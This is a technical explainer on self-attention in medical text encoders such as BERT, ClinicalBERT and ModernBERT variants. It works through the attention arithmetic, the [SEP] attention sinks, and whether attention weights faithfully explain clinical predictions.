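# Self-attention in medical text encoders: what attention weights show about meaning and predictions

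## Transformer encoders, medical text and the questions asked of attention

A transformer encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each vector reflects both the token and the surrounding text. In medicine, encoders identify diseases and drugs in clinical notes, remove patients' names, assign diagnosis codes and predict outcomes such as death in hospital. Self-attention is the step that brings in information from the surrounding text. For each token, it computes a set of attention weights, one for every token in the text. The weights in each set are between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and determine the proportions in which the encoder mixes information from those tokens.

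Software can display attention weights as a heat map over a note, which makes them tempting to interpret. Suppose a model flags pneumonia and a large weight falls on "consolidation". A doctor might conclude that the model connects the two terms, or that it flagged pneumonia because of that word. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights justify such conclusions. The argument is harder to resolve because the word "attention" refers to several different calculations.

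### From a note to vectors

Before an encoder can process a note, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In BERT, the model behind most of the older medical encoders, the vocabulary has 30,000 entries. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the vocabulary reflects those texts. Frequent words have their own entries, and the tokenizer splits other words into fragments that are in the vocabulary.

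*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) lists how BERT's original vocabulary splits common medical terms. "Diabetes" and "insulin" stay whole, but "hypertension" becomes two pieces, "naloxone" four (na, lo, xon, e) and "acetyltransferase" seven. This makes attention weights harder to interpret. "Overdose" has a separate weight to each of the four pieces of "naloxone", and the researcher has to decide whether to add them, average them or take the largest.

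The tokenizer also inserts markers. [CLS] goes at the start of every input, and its final vector represents the whole text when the task is to classify it. Devlin and colleagues caution that this vector is not a meaningful summary until the model is trained further on a task. [SEP] ends each segment, so an input can hold a pair of texts, such as a question and a passage.

Each token then receives a starting vector. In BERT it is a sum of three parts:

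starting vector = token vector + segment vector + position vector

The token vector comes from a table with one entry for each item in the vocabulary. The segment vector shows whether the token belongs to the first text or the second. The position vector gives the token's place in the sequence. The attention calculation itself does not depend on order, so without position information the encoder could not distinguish "fever, no cough" from "cough, no fever". BERT learns one position vector for each of 512 places, so it cannot take more than 512 tokens at once. Newer encoders use rotary positions, which *Clinical ModernBERT* (Lee, Wu and Chiang, 2025) describes. These rotate the query and the key, the two vectors that set a token's attention weights, by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the encoder compares a query with a key, position affects the result only through the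 distance between the two tokens.

The starting vectors pass through a stack of layers. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. Each layer replaces every token's vector of 768 numbers with a new one, and the last layer produces the contextual vectors.

### Fixed and contextual vectors

In medicine, "discharge" can mean the release of a patient from a hospital or fluid from an orifice or wound (Sabbir, Jimeno-Yepes and Kavuluru, 2016, *Knowledge-Based Biomedical Word Sense Disambiguation with Neural Concept Embeddings*). The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US catalogue that merges about 200 medical terminologies, gives each sense its own concept code. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe assign each word one fixed vector, so "discharge" has the same vector in "purulent discharge from the wound" and "discharge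 home on Friday", and that vector blends both senses. In an encoder, the two occurrences start from the same token vector, but self-attention mixes in "purulent" and "wound" in the first phrase and "home" in the second, so their final-layer vectors differ.

How much this helps depends on the training text. *Extracting UMLS Concepts from Medical Text* (Fraser, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2019) compared fixed and contextual vectors by feeding each to the same recurrent classifier (a network that processes words in sequence), which marked problems, tests and treatments in discharge summaries. The scores are F1, which combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of true items found. With vectors trained on clinical text, fixed GloVe scored 0.80 and contextual ELMo, a recurrent forerunner of BERT, scored 0.86. With vectors trained on general text, GloVe scored 0.79 and ELMo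 0.80. On research abstracts with 126 categories to tell apart, general GloVe beat both versions of ELMo.

### Training, and the medical encoders

The encoder learns from raw text by predicting hidden words, without labels for the senses of "discharge". Devlin and colleagues' procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask marker, and trains the network to predict the originals. It replaces a tenth of the chosen tokens with random ones and leaves another tenth unchanged, because the mask marker never appears in later use. For each chosen token, the network gives every vocabulary entry a probability, and the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the original token. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and rises to 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training adjusts the whole network, including the parameters behind the attention weights, to lower the average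 penalty, which does not depend on whether a person can interpret those weights. To predict the missing word in "purulent ___ from the incision", the network has to use "purulent" and "incision", and this is what makes the vectors contextual.

Fine-tuning then adapts the encoder to a task. A developer adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples. The layer takes the [CLS] vector as input for tasks about the whole text, or each token's vector for tasks such as marking drug names. This training usually changes every parameter, so the fine-tuned encoder's attention weights differ from the original's.

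Medical encoders repeat the hidden-word stage on medical text. BioBERT continued BERT's training on PubMed, the index of biomedical research. Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, trained BioBERT further on about two million notes from a Boston hospital's intensive-care database to make the best-known version of ClinicalBERT. Accuracy at judging whether one clinical statement follows from another rose from 77.6% with BERT to 80.8% with BioBERT and 82.7% with ClinicalBERT. The paper also lists the nearest neighbours of "discharge", which were "admission", "wave" and "sight" in BioBERT and all concerned hospital operations in ClinicalBERT. Because each model has only one list per word, the comparison shows which sense dominates the training text but not that the word's vector changes from sentence to sentence.

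Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from scratch, using only PubMed abstracts. Its vocabulary also comes from those abstracts and includes "naloxone" as a single token. PubMedBERT averaged 81.2 on a suite of biomedical tasks, compared with 80.3 for BioBERT and 77.3 for ClinicalBERT. ClinicalBERT was at a disadvantage because the suite contains research abstracts and no clinical notes.

All three models are now dated, and their 512-token limit cuts off many discharge summaries. Most of their successors build on ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign that takes 8,192 tokens. Lee and colleagues released Clinical ModernBERT in April 2025. Two months later, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) presented *BioClinical ModernBERT*, whose training corpus of 53.5 billion tokens draws on 20 clinical datasets. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) introduced ModernBERT-bio in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves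 Encoder Continued Pretraining*. It scores 61 to PubMedBERT's 52 at identifying conditions from whole hospital notes, but PubMedBERT is still better at finding names in short abstracts. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) presents French models, and *CardioLM*, by Danu, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues (2026), presents a family of cardiology models in seven languages. Danu and colleagues found that extra cardiology text made their encoders up to eight times better at predicting hidden words, on their measure, but changed F1 for finding diseases, symptoms, procedures and drugs by at most 0.04.

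Some of ModernBERT's layers are local: a token can draw only on its neighbours, so a missing long-distance link there results from the design, not from the medical content. The model also computes attention in blocks without storing the full table of weights, so researchers have to compute it separately.

Generative models are now an alternative to encoders for much of this work. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned generative models with at least 13 billion parameters beat two BERT models at marking up case reports (F1 of 0.88 to 0.91, against 0.84). Encoders remain useful for processing records in bulk on modest hardware, especially where the output must identify exact places in the source. For removing personal data, for instance, *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) found that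 an encoder was more accurate than generative models that fit on one graphics processor, and 30 to 1,100 times faster.

### What "medical meaning" covers

To understand a clinical note, a reader has to know which sense of a word like "discharge" is meant. Negation matters at least as much, since "no evidence of pneumonia" contains the word "pneumonia". So do uncertainty and whose finding it is. The corpus that Han and colleagues used distinguishes findings that a doctor affirms, denies or only suspects, and separates the patient's findings from someone else's.

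Training on medical text does not guarantee success here. In *Where do Clinical Language Models Break Down?*, MacLean and Wong describe a test pair in which a man "was prescribed antibiotics", followed by the statement "the patient is not infected". BERT correctly labelled the pair a contradiction, but ClinicalBERT classified the second statement as following from the first. Several of ClinicalBERT's other errors also involved negation, and MacLean and Wong suspect that negation was the cause, but they had only a handful of examples and could not explain why plain BERT succeeded.

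A reader also has to work out which finding each modifier belongs to. In "small left effusion, unchanged; new opacity on the right", "new" describes the opacity and "unchanged" describes the effusion. Sounack and colleagues tested their encoder on chest X-ray sentences in which two experts had marked anatomical locations, their attributes, the values of those attributes and any change. Scores on this task are high even without medical training. In Touchent and de la Clergerie's runs, general ModernBERT scored 94.0 and BioClinical ModernBERT 94.8. But the task labels tokens one by one, so a model can recognise "new" as a change and "right" as a location without linking either to the correct finding.

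Relations between concepts are even harder to identify, for instance whether a sentence states that one drug interacts with another. Gu and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on how the task was set up. PubMedBERT scored 37.0 when they left the drug names in place and predicted from the [CLS] vector, and 82.4 when they replaced the two names in question with placeholders. Without placeholders, nothing clearly marks which pair the model should judge, and it can memorise pairs of names instead of using the surrounding words.

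A relation between words in a sentence is also different from a similarity in their meanings. "Lungs" and "pulmonary" share a concept code in UMLS, and Michalopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained *UmlsBERT* to accept any word that shares the hidden word's code as a correct answer. An encoder may place such words close together because of its training, regardless of how they are related in a particular note.

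### Three kinds of attention

Self-attention operates inside the encoder, among the tokens of one text. For a 500-token note, the base version of BERT computes 500 × 500 attention weights in each of its 144 heads, or 36 million in total.

Pooling attention comes after the encoder and summarises its output for a prediction. It gives each output vector *h*ᵢ one weight *a*ᵢ and adds up the weighted vectors, *c* = Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. An output layer then predicts from *c*. The same note has only 500 of these weights. The encoder need not be a transformer, and in much of the debate over attention it was a recurrent network.

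Label attention is pooling attention with a separate set of weights for each possible label. With 50 diagnosis codes, the note has 50 summaries and 25,000 weights, and the model can use different phrases to predict diabetes than to predict a hip fracture. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) describes a model that applies label attention to the output of a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text and has no self-attention.

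A result about one of these calculations does not carry over to another. Pooling and label weights act right before the prediction, whereas a self-attention weight in BERT's third layer is followed by nine more layers of mixing. But pooling weights on top of a transformer apply to contextual vectors, so a large weight on "pneumonia" may pass on information that came from the "no" in front of it.

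### What a weight could show

An explanation of a prediction is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if a human reader finds it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a model might predict diabetes largely from the letterhead of an endocrine clinic, because most of its positive training examples came from there. A heat map that highlights "metformin" would then convince a doctor but misrepresent the model. A faithful heat map would highlight the letterhead, even though this would look absurd to the doctor.

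Researchers often compare attention weights with gradient-based scores, which measure a token's importance by how much the output changes when the token's vector changes slightly. A simple score is the size of the derivative, ‖∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ‖, where *y* is the model's output and *x*ᵢ is the starting vector of token *i*. Unlike a single attention weight, the derivative accounts for every path from the token to the output. But it describes only tiny changes, so it may not predict the effect of a large one, such as deleting a word. A disagreement between attention and gradients therefore doesn't by itself show that the gradient is right.

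Claims about attention weights come in three strengths, and each needs its own evidence. The weakest is that weights control how much a head takes from each token. This is close to a description of the arithmetic, although the amount also depends on the token's value vector. A stronger claim is that weights track meaning, so that a head links "no" to "pneumonia", or a modifier to its finding, reliably enough to match the judgement of a linguist or a doctor. The strongest is that weights explain predictions, which requires evidence that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used to make the prediction. A head might match every negation to its finding even if the model does not use that head to predict death in hospital, and the prediction might instead depend on weights that fall on punctuation.

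Gu and colleagues showed attention maps for two examples that BioBERT got wrong and PubMedBERT got right, and concluded that a medical vocabulary let their model "learn better attention patterns and make correct predictions". The vocabulary may well have done both, but two chosen examples cannot establish that the patterns are better in general, and the maps alone cannot show that those patterns produced the correct predictions. Testing that would require changing the attention weights and seeing whether the predictions changed.

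## How an attention head computes weights and builds context

A head takes in one vector per token and produces a new vector per token, which combines information from across the text. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer for machine translation, wrote the calculation in one line:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

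BERT uses the same formula. *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of queries, keys and values, with one row for each token, and *d* is the number of entries in a query or key. The product *QK*ᵀ compares every query with every key. The softmax function turns the results into attention weights, and multiplying these weights by *V* mixes the values in those proportions.

### Queries, keys and values

The head multiplies each token's vector *x* by three matrices:

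*q* = *xA*, *k* = *xB*, *v* = *xC*

In BERT-base, *x* has 768 numbers and the query, key and value have 64 each, so each matrix has 768 rows and 64 columns. BERT also adds a constant vector, called a bias, to each result. All tokens go through the same three matrices, which stay fixed once training ends, whereas the attention weights come out differently for each text. (Engineers also call a network's fixed parameters "weights", but attention weights are not parameters.)

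In the first layer, *x* is the token's starting vector. In later layers, it is the token's output vector from the previous layer, so the query for "discharge" in the third layer may already reflect the words around it.

*A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026) gives the usual informal reading of queries, keys and values. The query describes the information a position needs, the key is a description for queries to match, and the value is the information that goes into the output. This helps readers remember the three roles, but training does not enforce it, and a query may not correspond to anything a person could put into words.

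### From dot products to weights

The head compares a query with a key by computing their dot product, which means multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. For example, in the phrase "wound discharge noted", the query of "discharge" might have a dot product of 4 with the key of "wound", 2 with its own key and 0 with the key of "noted". If *d* is 4, dividing these by √*d* = 2 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0.

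Softmax then raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

weight of token *j* = *e*^(score of *j*) / sum of *e*^(score) over all tokens

| Token | Dot product | Scaled score | *e*^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wound | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| discharge | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| noted | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| Total | | | 11.107 | 1 |

The weights add up to 1 because softmax divides each number in the fourth column by that column's total. They are all positive, even for tokens with negative scores, because *e* raised to any power is positive.

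These three weights form the "discharge" row of the full table. Each row adds up to 1, but a column, which contains the weights one token receives from every token, including itself, need not add up to 1. If all 500 tokens in a note gave the same token a weight of 0.3, its column would add up to 150. Saying that a token "gets a lot of attention" is therefore incomplete without specifying which tokens the attention comes from.

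A token's weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. If the phrase had a fourth token with a scaled score of 2, the weight of "wound" would fall from 0.665 to 0.40, even with its own score unchanged. In a 500-token note where all scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.002, so a weight of 0.05 would be large in a note that long but small in a three-word phrase.

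### Why the formula divides by √*d*

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division with a simple case. Suppose the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The product of two such entries also has mean 0 and variance 1. When independent numbers are summed, their variances add, so a dot product over *d* pairs of entries has variance *d* and a typical size (standard deviation) of √*d*. With BERT's 64 entries, the typical size is 8, and dividing by √64 brings it back to 1.

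Large scores are a problem because they make softmax barely respond to small changes in the scores. If two tokens have scores that differ by 8, their weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003. The slope of a weight *a* with respect to its own score is *a*(1 − *a*), which here is about 0.0003. If the scores differ by 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the slope is 0.20, nearly 600 times as large. Training adjusts the matrices by following these slopes, so a head with very large scores would learn slowly.

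Vaswani and colleagues only suspected that this was why an earlier study had found that, for large *d*, unscaled dot products did worse than scores from a small neural network. Their argument fits the start of training best, since trained queries and keys are no longer independent random numbers. Even with scaling, a trained head can give almost all its weight to one token.

The divisor also affects how concentrated the weights are. Without it, the weights in the example would be 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Some analyses include a further divisor, the temperature. As *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* notes, a low temperature gives more weight to the largest scores, and a high one makes the weights more even. How strongly a word stands out in a heat map therefore depends partly on scaling, even when the order of the scores stays the same.

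### "Discharge" in two contexts

The head's output for "discharge" is the sum of the three values, each multiplied by its weight. A real value has 64 entries. Here each has two, and for illustration the first stands for fluid from a wound and the second for leaving hospital. Let "wound" have the value (3, 0), "discharge" (1, 1) and "noted" (0, 0):

0.665 × (3, 0) + 0.245 × (1, 1) + 0.090 × (0, 0) = (2.24, 0.245)

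Now take "discharge home today". In the first layer, leaving position aside, "discharge" has the same query, key and value as before. Its dot product with its own key is still 2. Let "home" have a dot product of 4 and the value (0, 3), and "today" a dot product of 0 and the value (0, 0). The weights are 0.245 for "discharge", 0.665 for "home" and 0.090 for "today":

0.245 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (0, 3) + 0.090 × (0, 0) = (0.245, 2.24)

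The set of weights is the same, but the output now points to leaving hospital instead of fluid because the values are different. A heat map of the weights leaves out the values, so it would show one dark, one medium and one pale word for each phrase. A reader could guess that "wound" and "home" change "discharge" in different ways, but only from knowing English, and the guess could be wrong. If the value of "wound" were (0, 0), its weight would still be 0.665, yet it would add nothing to the output. Some researchers therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of its weighted value vector instead of by the weight alone.

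Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) make the same point algebraically in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The matrices *A* and *B* determine which tokens a head takes information from, and *C* and the output matrix determine what information it takes and how it writes the result. They call these two functions "completely separable". They analysed decoders, which are transformers that generate text, but this part of the algebra is the same in an encoder.

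The features that set a head's attention weights can be unrelated to the information its values pass on. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained a single head on an artificial task. Each of 16 vectors contained some features to match on and an unrelated label, one of ten. The head had to find the vector whose features matched a query and return its label, and in most settings it was right 99% of the time. The separation may be less clean in language models, since a token's key and value both come from the same vector. But *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* also cautions that the features that matter for a head's output are not necessarily the ones that determine its attention scores.

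The second phrase also shows why it helps that an encoder can use words on both sides of a token. Decoders block attention to later tokens by setting those tokens' scores to minus infinity before softmax, which makes their weights exactly 0. In "discharge home today", a decoder's vector for "discharge" could not include anything from "home". Devlin and colleagues expected this restriction to hurt tasks that need context from both directions, so they designed BERT without it.

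### Several heads in one layer

An attention head has only one set of weights for each token, so it has to blend information from different words. In "no new effusion", the vector for "effusion" should reflect both "no" and "new". One head could give each a weight of 0.5, but it would then pass on the average of their values. Two heads can keep the information separate if one puts most of its weight on "no" and the other on "new". Vaswani and colleagues said they used several heads to avoid this averaging.

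Each of the 12 heads in a BERT-base layer has its own *A*, *B* and *C* and works with 768/12 = 64 dimensions, so together they take about as much computation as one head with 768 dimensions.

Vaswani and colleagues varied the number of heads in an English-to-German translation model while holding the amount of computation constant. They scored its translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The model scored 24.9 with one head, 25.8 with eight or sixteen, and 25.4 with 32, where each head had only 16 dimensions. In a separate test, they kept eight heads but cut the queries and keys from 64 entries to 16, and the score fell from 25.8 to 25.1. Several heads therefore help, as long as each has enough dimensions to compare tokens well. However, these are modest differences in one translation model, and they don't establish how many heads a clinical encoder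 needs.

The layer joins the 12 outputs end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, and multiplies them by an output matrix with 768 rows and columns. This step is the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to giving each head *h* its own slice *O*ₕ of the output matrix and adding up the results. For token *i*:

attention output = sum over all heads *h* and tokens *j* of *a*ₕᵢⱼ *v*ₕⱼ *O*ₕ

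Here *a*ₕᵢⱼ is the weight that token *i* gives token *j* in head *h*, and *v*ₕⱼ is that head's value for token *j*. The heads' outputs are added together, so they can reinforce or cancel each other. For example, two heads might both give "no" a weight of 0.8 but push the vector for "effusion" in opposite directions. A heat map of the weights averaged over heads would show strong attention to "no" even though its net effect was small.

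A head's apparent job in a few examples may not be a separate part of the computation. Vaswani and colleagues inspected examples from their own encoder and concluded that heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks". In one example, several heads connected "making" with "more difficult" later in the sentence. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes small transformers whose task required several independent calculations, so the correct division was known in advance. Those calculations did not have to fall into separate heads, because the task constrained only the heads' combined contribution.

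### The rest of the layer

Next, the residual connection adds the attention output to the token's incoming vector, so the output updates that vector instead of replacing it. Suppose "discharge" came in as (1, 1) and the output projection left the head's result unchanged. The sum would be (3.24, 1.245) in the wound phrase and (1.245, 3.24) in the other. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that in BERT-base, other tokens account on average for only about 19% of the result after the normalisation step that follows.

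Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(*y*) = (*y* − mean) / standard deviation × *γ* + *β*

The learned vectors *γ* and *β* rescale and shift each entry, respectively. Before that step, (2, 4, 6, 8) and (4, 8, 12, 16) both become (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Because normalization removes a vector's overall size, an attention update of a given length has more effect when added to a short vector than to a long one.

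The last part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each, and reduces them to 768 again. Without GELU, the expansion and reduction would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. A second residual connection and normalisation complete the layer.

| Step in a BERT-base layer | Sizes | Moves information between tokens? |
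|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 768 → 64 for each, in 12 heads | No |
| Weights and weighted sum of values | 12 outputs of 64 | Yes |
| Output projection | 768 → 768 | No |
| Residual connection and normalisation | 768 | No |
| Feed-forward network | 768 → 3,072 → 768 | No |
| Residual connection and normalisation | 768 | No |

Only the weighted sum moves information between tokens, so whatever "discharge" gains from "wound" has to come through attention in some layer, which supports the claim that weights route information. But attention is a minor part of the model by size. The sizes in the table imply that the 12 layers hold about 85 million of BERT-base's 110 million parameters, and two-thirds of those 85 million are in the feed-forward networks. The query and key matrices, which turn token vectors into weights, have about 14 million. A feed-forward network can also change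 what attention has brought in. For example, it might respond to the combination of "no" and "effusion" in one vector in a way that neither word would cause alone, and the attention weights of that layer would not show this.

### Why the weights are not symmetric

The attention weight from "pneumonia" to "no" generally differs from the weight from "no" to "pneumonia". The first depends on the dot product of the query for "pneumonia" and the key for "no", and the second on the dot product of the query for "no" and the key for "pneumonia". Queries and keys come from different matrices, so the two dot products usually differ.

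Even if two tokens had equal scores for each other, their weights could differ, because softmax normalizes each row separately. In the example, "discharge" has a scaled score of 2 for "wound" and gives it a weight of 0.665. If "wound" had a scaled score of 2 for all three tokens, it would give "discharge" a weight of only 0.333.

Models differ in how symmetric their scores are. Without biases, the score before scaling is *xᵢABᵀxⱼᵀ*, so the scores are symmetric when the combined matrix *AB*ᵀ is symmetric. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured this matrix's symmetry in each layer, on a scale where 1 means fully symmetric and a large random matrix is near 0. The median across layers was 0.51 for BERT-base, 0.18 for ModernBERT-base and 0.00 for LLaMA3-8B, a decoder.

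They attribute the difference between encoders and decoders to training. When an encoder learns to predict hidden words, "wound" can help to predict "discharge" and "discharge" can help to predict "wound", so training on such pairs pushes the matrix toward symmetry. A decoder predicts each word only from earlier ones. This explains less well why ModernBERT, which also trains on hidden words, has a low figure. The measure also describes a whole layer, whose combined matrix could be fairly symmetric even if its individual heads were not. For example, one head might give weight from verbs to their objects and another from objects to their verbs.

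The direction of an attention weight matters for clinical questions. A researcher who wants to know whether the vector for "pneumonia" incorporates the negation needs the weight in the row for "pneumonia" and the column for "no". The weight in the row for "no" and the column for "pneumonia" affects the vector for "no".

### A match need not be a similarity of meaning

A high weight means that a query matched a key better than it matched the other keys in the text. The two tokens don't have to be similar, because training can shape queries and keys to fit any relationship that helps prediction. A verb's query can match the keys of its possible objects, and a finding's query can match the key of "no". In the example, the weight from "discharge" to "wound" is 0.665, while the weight from "discharge" to itself is 0.245. If matching depended on similarity, a token would usually match itself best.

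Lee, Belinkov and colleagues looked for the features behind such matches in two decoders, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads matched on meaning. Given a list of items and a category, such as fruits, these heads gave most weight to the items in the category. When the researchers swapped the part of the keys that encoded category, much, but not all, of the attention moved to items from another category, so other features also contributed.

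In another test, each prompt placed nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. Some heads matched partly on the object's identity and partly on its order in the list. Changing the part of the keys that encoded either one moved some of the attention, and changing both parts moved most of it. A high weight on the right box could therefore come from "jam" or from "second in the list", and the weight alone does not show which. The same ambiguity could arise in a list of drugs and doses, although nobody has shown that medical encoders use order this way.

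*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) explains that an attention score adds up the interactions between every feature of one token and every feature of the other. If each token has ten active features, the score has 100 terms, so there is often no single reason for its value. One pair of features may raise the score because the words belong together, as "if" and "then" do, while another lowers it because the words are far apart.

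Some matches have little to do with meaning. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports heads in BERT that give most of their weight to separator tokens or to a token at a fixed distance, and others that spread it broadly over the sentence. The bias that BERT adds to each query can also favour a token regardless of context. It contributes the same amount to a given key's score for every query in the text, so a key that aligns with the bias has an advantage throughout.

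Models that need similarity of meaning can compute it directly. Greco, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Weakly Supervised Transformer to Support Rare Disease Diagnosis*, built a model to find patients with rare lung diseases from the codes and concepts in their records. Before the encoder runs, the model compares each concept with the target disease by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*e*₁ · *e*₂) / (‖*e*₁‖ ‖*e*₂‖)

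Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the concepts' vectors. Swapping them doesn't change the result, and a concept's similarity to itself is 1, the maximum. The model passes only the concepts closest to the target to the encoder. It also replaces word order with a vector for how often each concept appears in the record. Self-attention then calculates its own weights among concepts the filter has already chosen for their similarity to the disease. If a heat map of this model showed only concepts related to pulmonary hypertension, the filter would be enough to explain that, whatever the attention weights were.

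## How much information each weight passes on

In BERT, the separator token [SEP] is the clearest example of a mismatch between a token's attention weight and how much information a head gets from it. [SEP] has no meaning of its own but receives a very large share of the attention weight.

### The separator token in BERT

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens and averaged the attention weights in each head. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the total weight went to [SEP]. Each passage had two paragraphs and therefore two [SEP] tokens, which would have received about 1.6% of the total if the weights were even. [CLS] received large weights in the early layers, as did full stops and commas in the last layers. A separately trained version of BERT had a similar pattern, so it was probably not an accident of one training run.

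Clark and colleagues suggest that [SEP] serves as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In one head in layer 8, for example, the objects of verbs gave most of their weight to their verbs, while words that were not nouns mostly gave theirs to [SEP]. If the head links objects to verbs, it has no information to add to most other words. Another possible explanation is that [SEP] collects a summary of its segment for other tokens to use. That would require [SEP] to take information from the whole segment, but it gave more than 90% of its weight to itself and the other [SEP].

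They also computed the derivative of BERT's masked-word prediction loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward, the derivatives for weights on [SEP] were very small, so small changes to these weights alone would hardly have changed the predictions. This is good evidence that [SEP] itself contributes little. But each derivative measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. The weights in an attention head add up to 1, so lowering the weight on [SEP] raises the weights on other tokens. A large weight on [SEP] can matter a great deal because it limits what the head takes from the rest of the text.

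### Weight times vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

contribution of token *j* to token *i* = *a*ᵢⱼ × ‖*v*ⱼ*O*‖

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and *v*ⱼ*O*, the transformed value vector, is token *j*'s value after the head's part of the output projection.

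Suppose a head updates "lesions" in the text "no lesions [SEP]", with these weights and lengths:

| Token | Weight | Length of transformed value | Contribution | Share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 70% |
| lesions | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 12% |
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 19% |

The token "no" contributes the most, nearly four times as much as [SEP], even though a heat map of the weights would show [SEP] as by far the most important token.

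Some researchers leave special tokens out of their heat maps. *A Primer in BERTology*, a 2020 review, warns against drawing conclusions from such maps if the special tokens affect the model's output. In the example, leaving out [SEP] would rescale the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the contribution of "no" would appear to be 1.50 instead of 0.30. The map would still rank the words correctly, but it would greatly overstate how much the head changes "lesions".

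Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT-base, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages. The large shares of [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation mostly disappeared, because large weights on these tokens tend to go with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the no-op reading, because it shows how a head can give [SEP] most of its weight and still take little information from it.

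Weights and contributions are closer for ordinary words but still differ. Vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their average, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Common words tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), but attention weights were hardly related to frequency (0.06). Short vectors make sense for "the" and "of", but "no" is both very common and essential in clinical notes. A trend across Wikipedia words cannot show how a medical encoder treats "no".

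A translation test gives some evidence that contributions also match human judgement better than weights do. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and used its attention to match each English word with a German word, then compared the matches with pairs that people had marked. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 with weights and 25.0 with contributions. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. However, the test used attention from one text to another, not self-attention.

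The measure also includes only a vector's length, not its direction. If the vectors from "no" and "lesions" pointed in opposite directions, they would partly cancel, and adding their lengths would overstate the change. Vectors from different heads can cancel in the same way, so Kobayashi and colleagues add a token's vectors from all the heads in a layer before measuring the length.

### Why attention sinks form

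[SEP] in BERT is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of the text's content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named this pattern. The paper mainly studies generative models, where the sink is usually the first token, but it also includes an example from BERT with high weights on [SEP] in most layers.

Sinks are useful because softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head cannot give every token a weight of 0 when it has nothing to add. If "lesions" could attend only to itself and "no", every possible set of weights would produce a sizeable vector. When a token with a very short value vector is also available, the head can put the unneeded weight there, which adds little to the output.

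*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on encoders. The researchers wanted to compress models by storing their numbers in 8 bits, which works badly when a few of the numbers are extremely large. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, more than 97% of the extreme numbers in two late layers occurred at [SEP], full stops and commas. An attention head linked to these numbers gave almost all its weight to the same tokens, whose value vectors were small.

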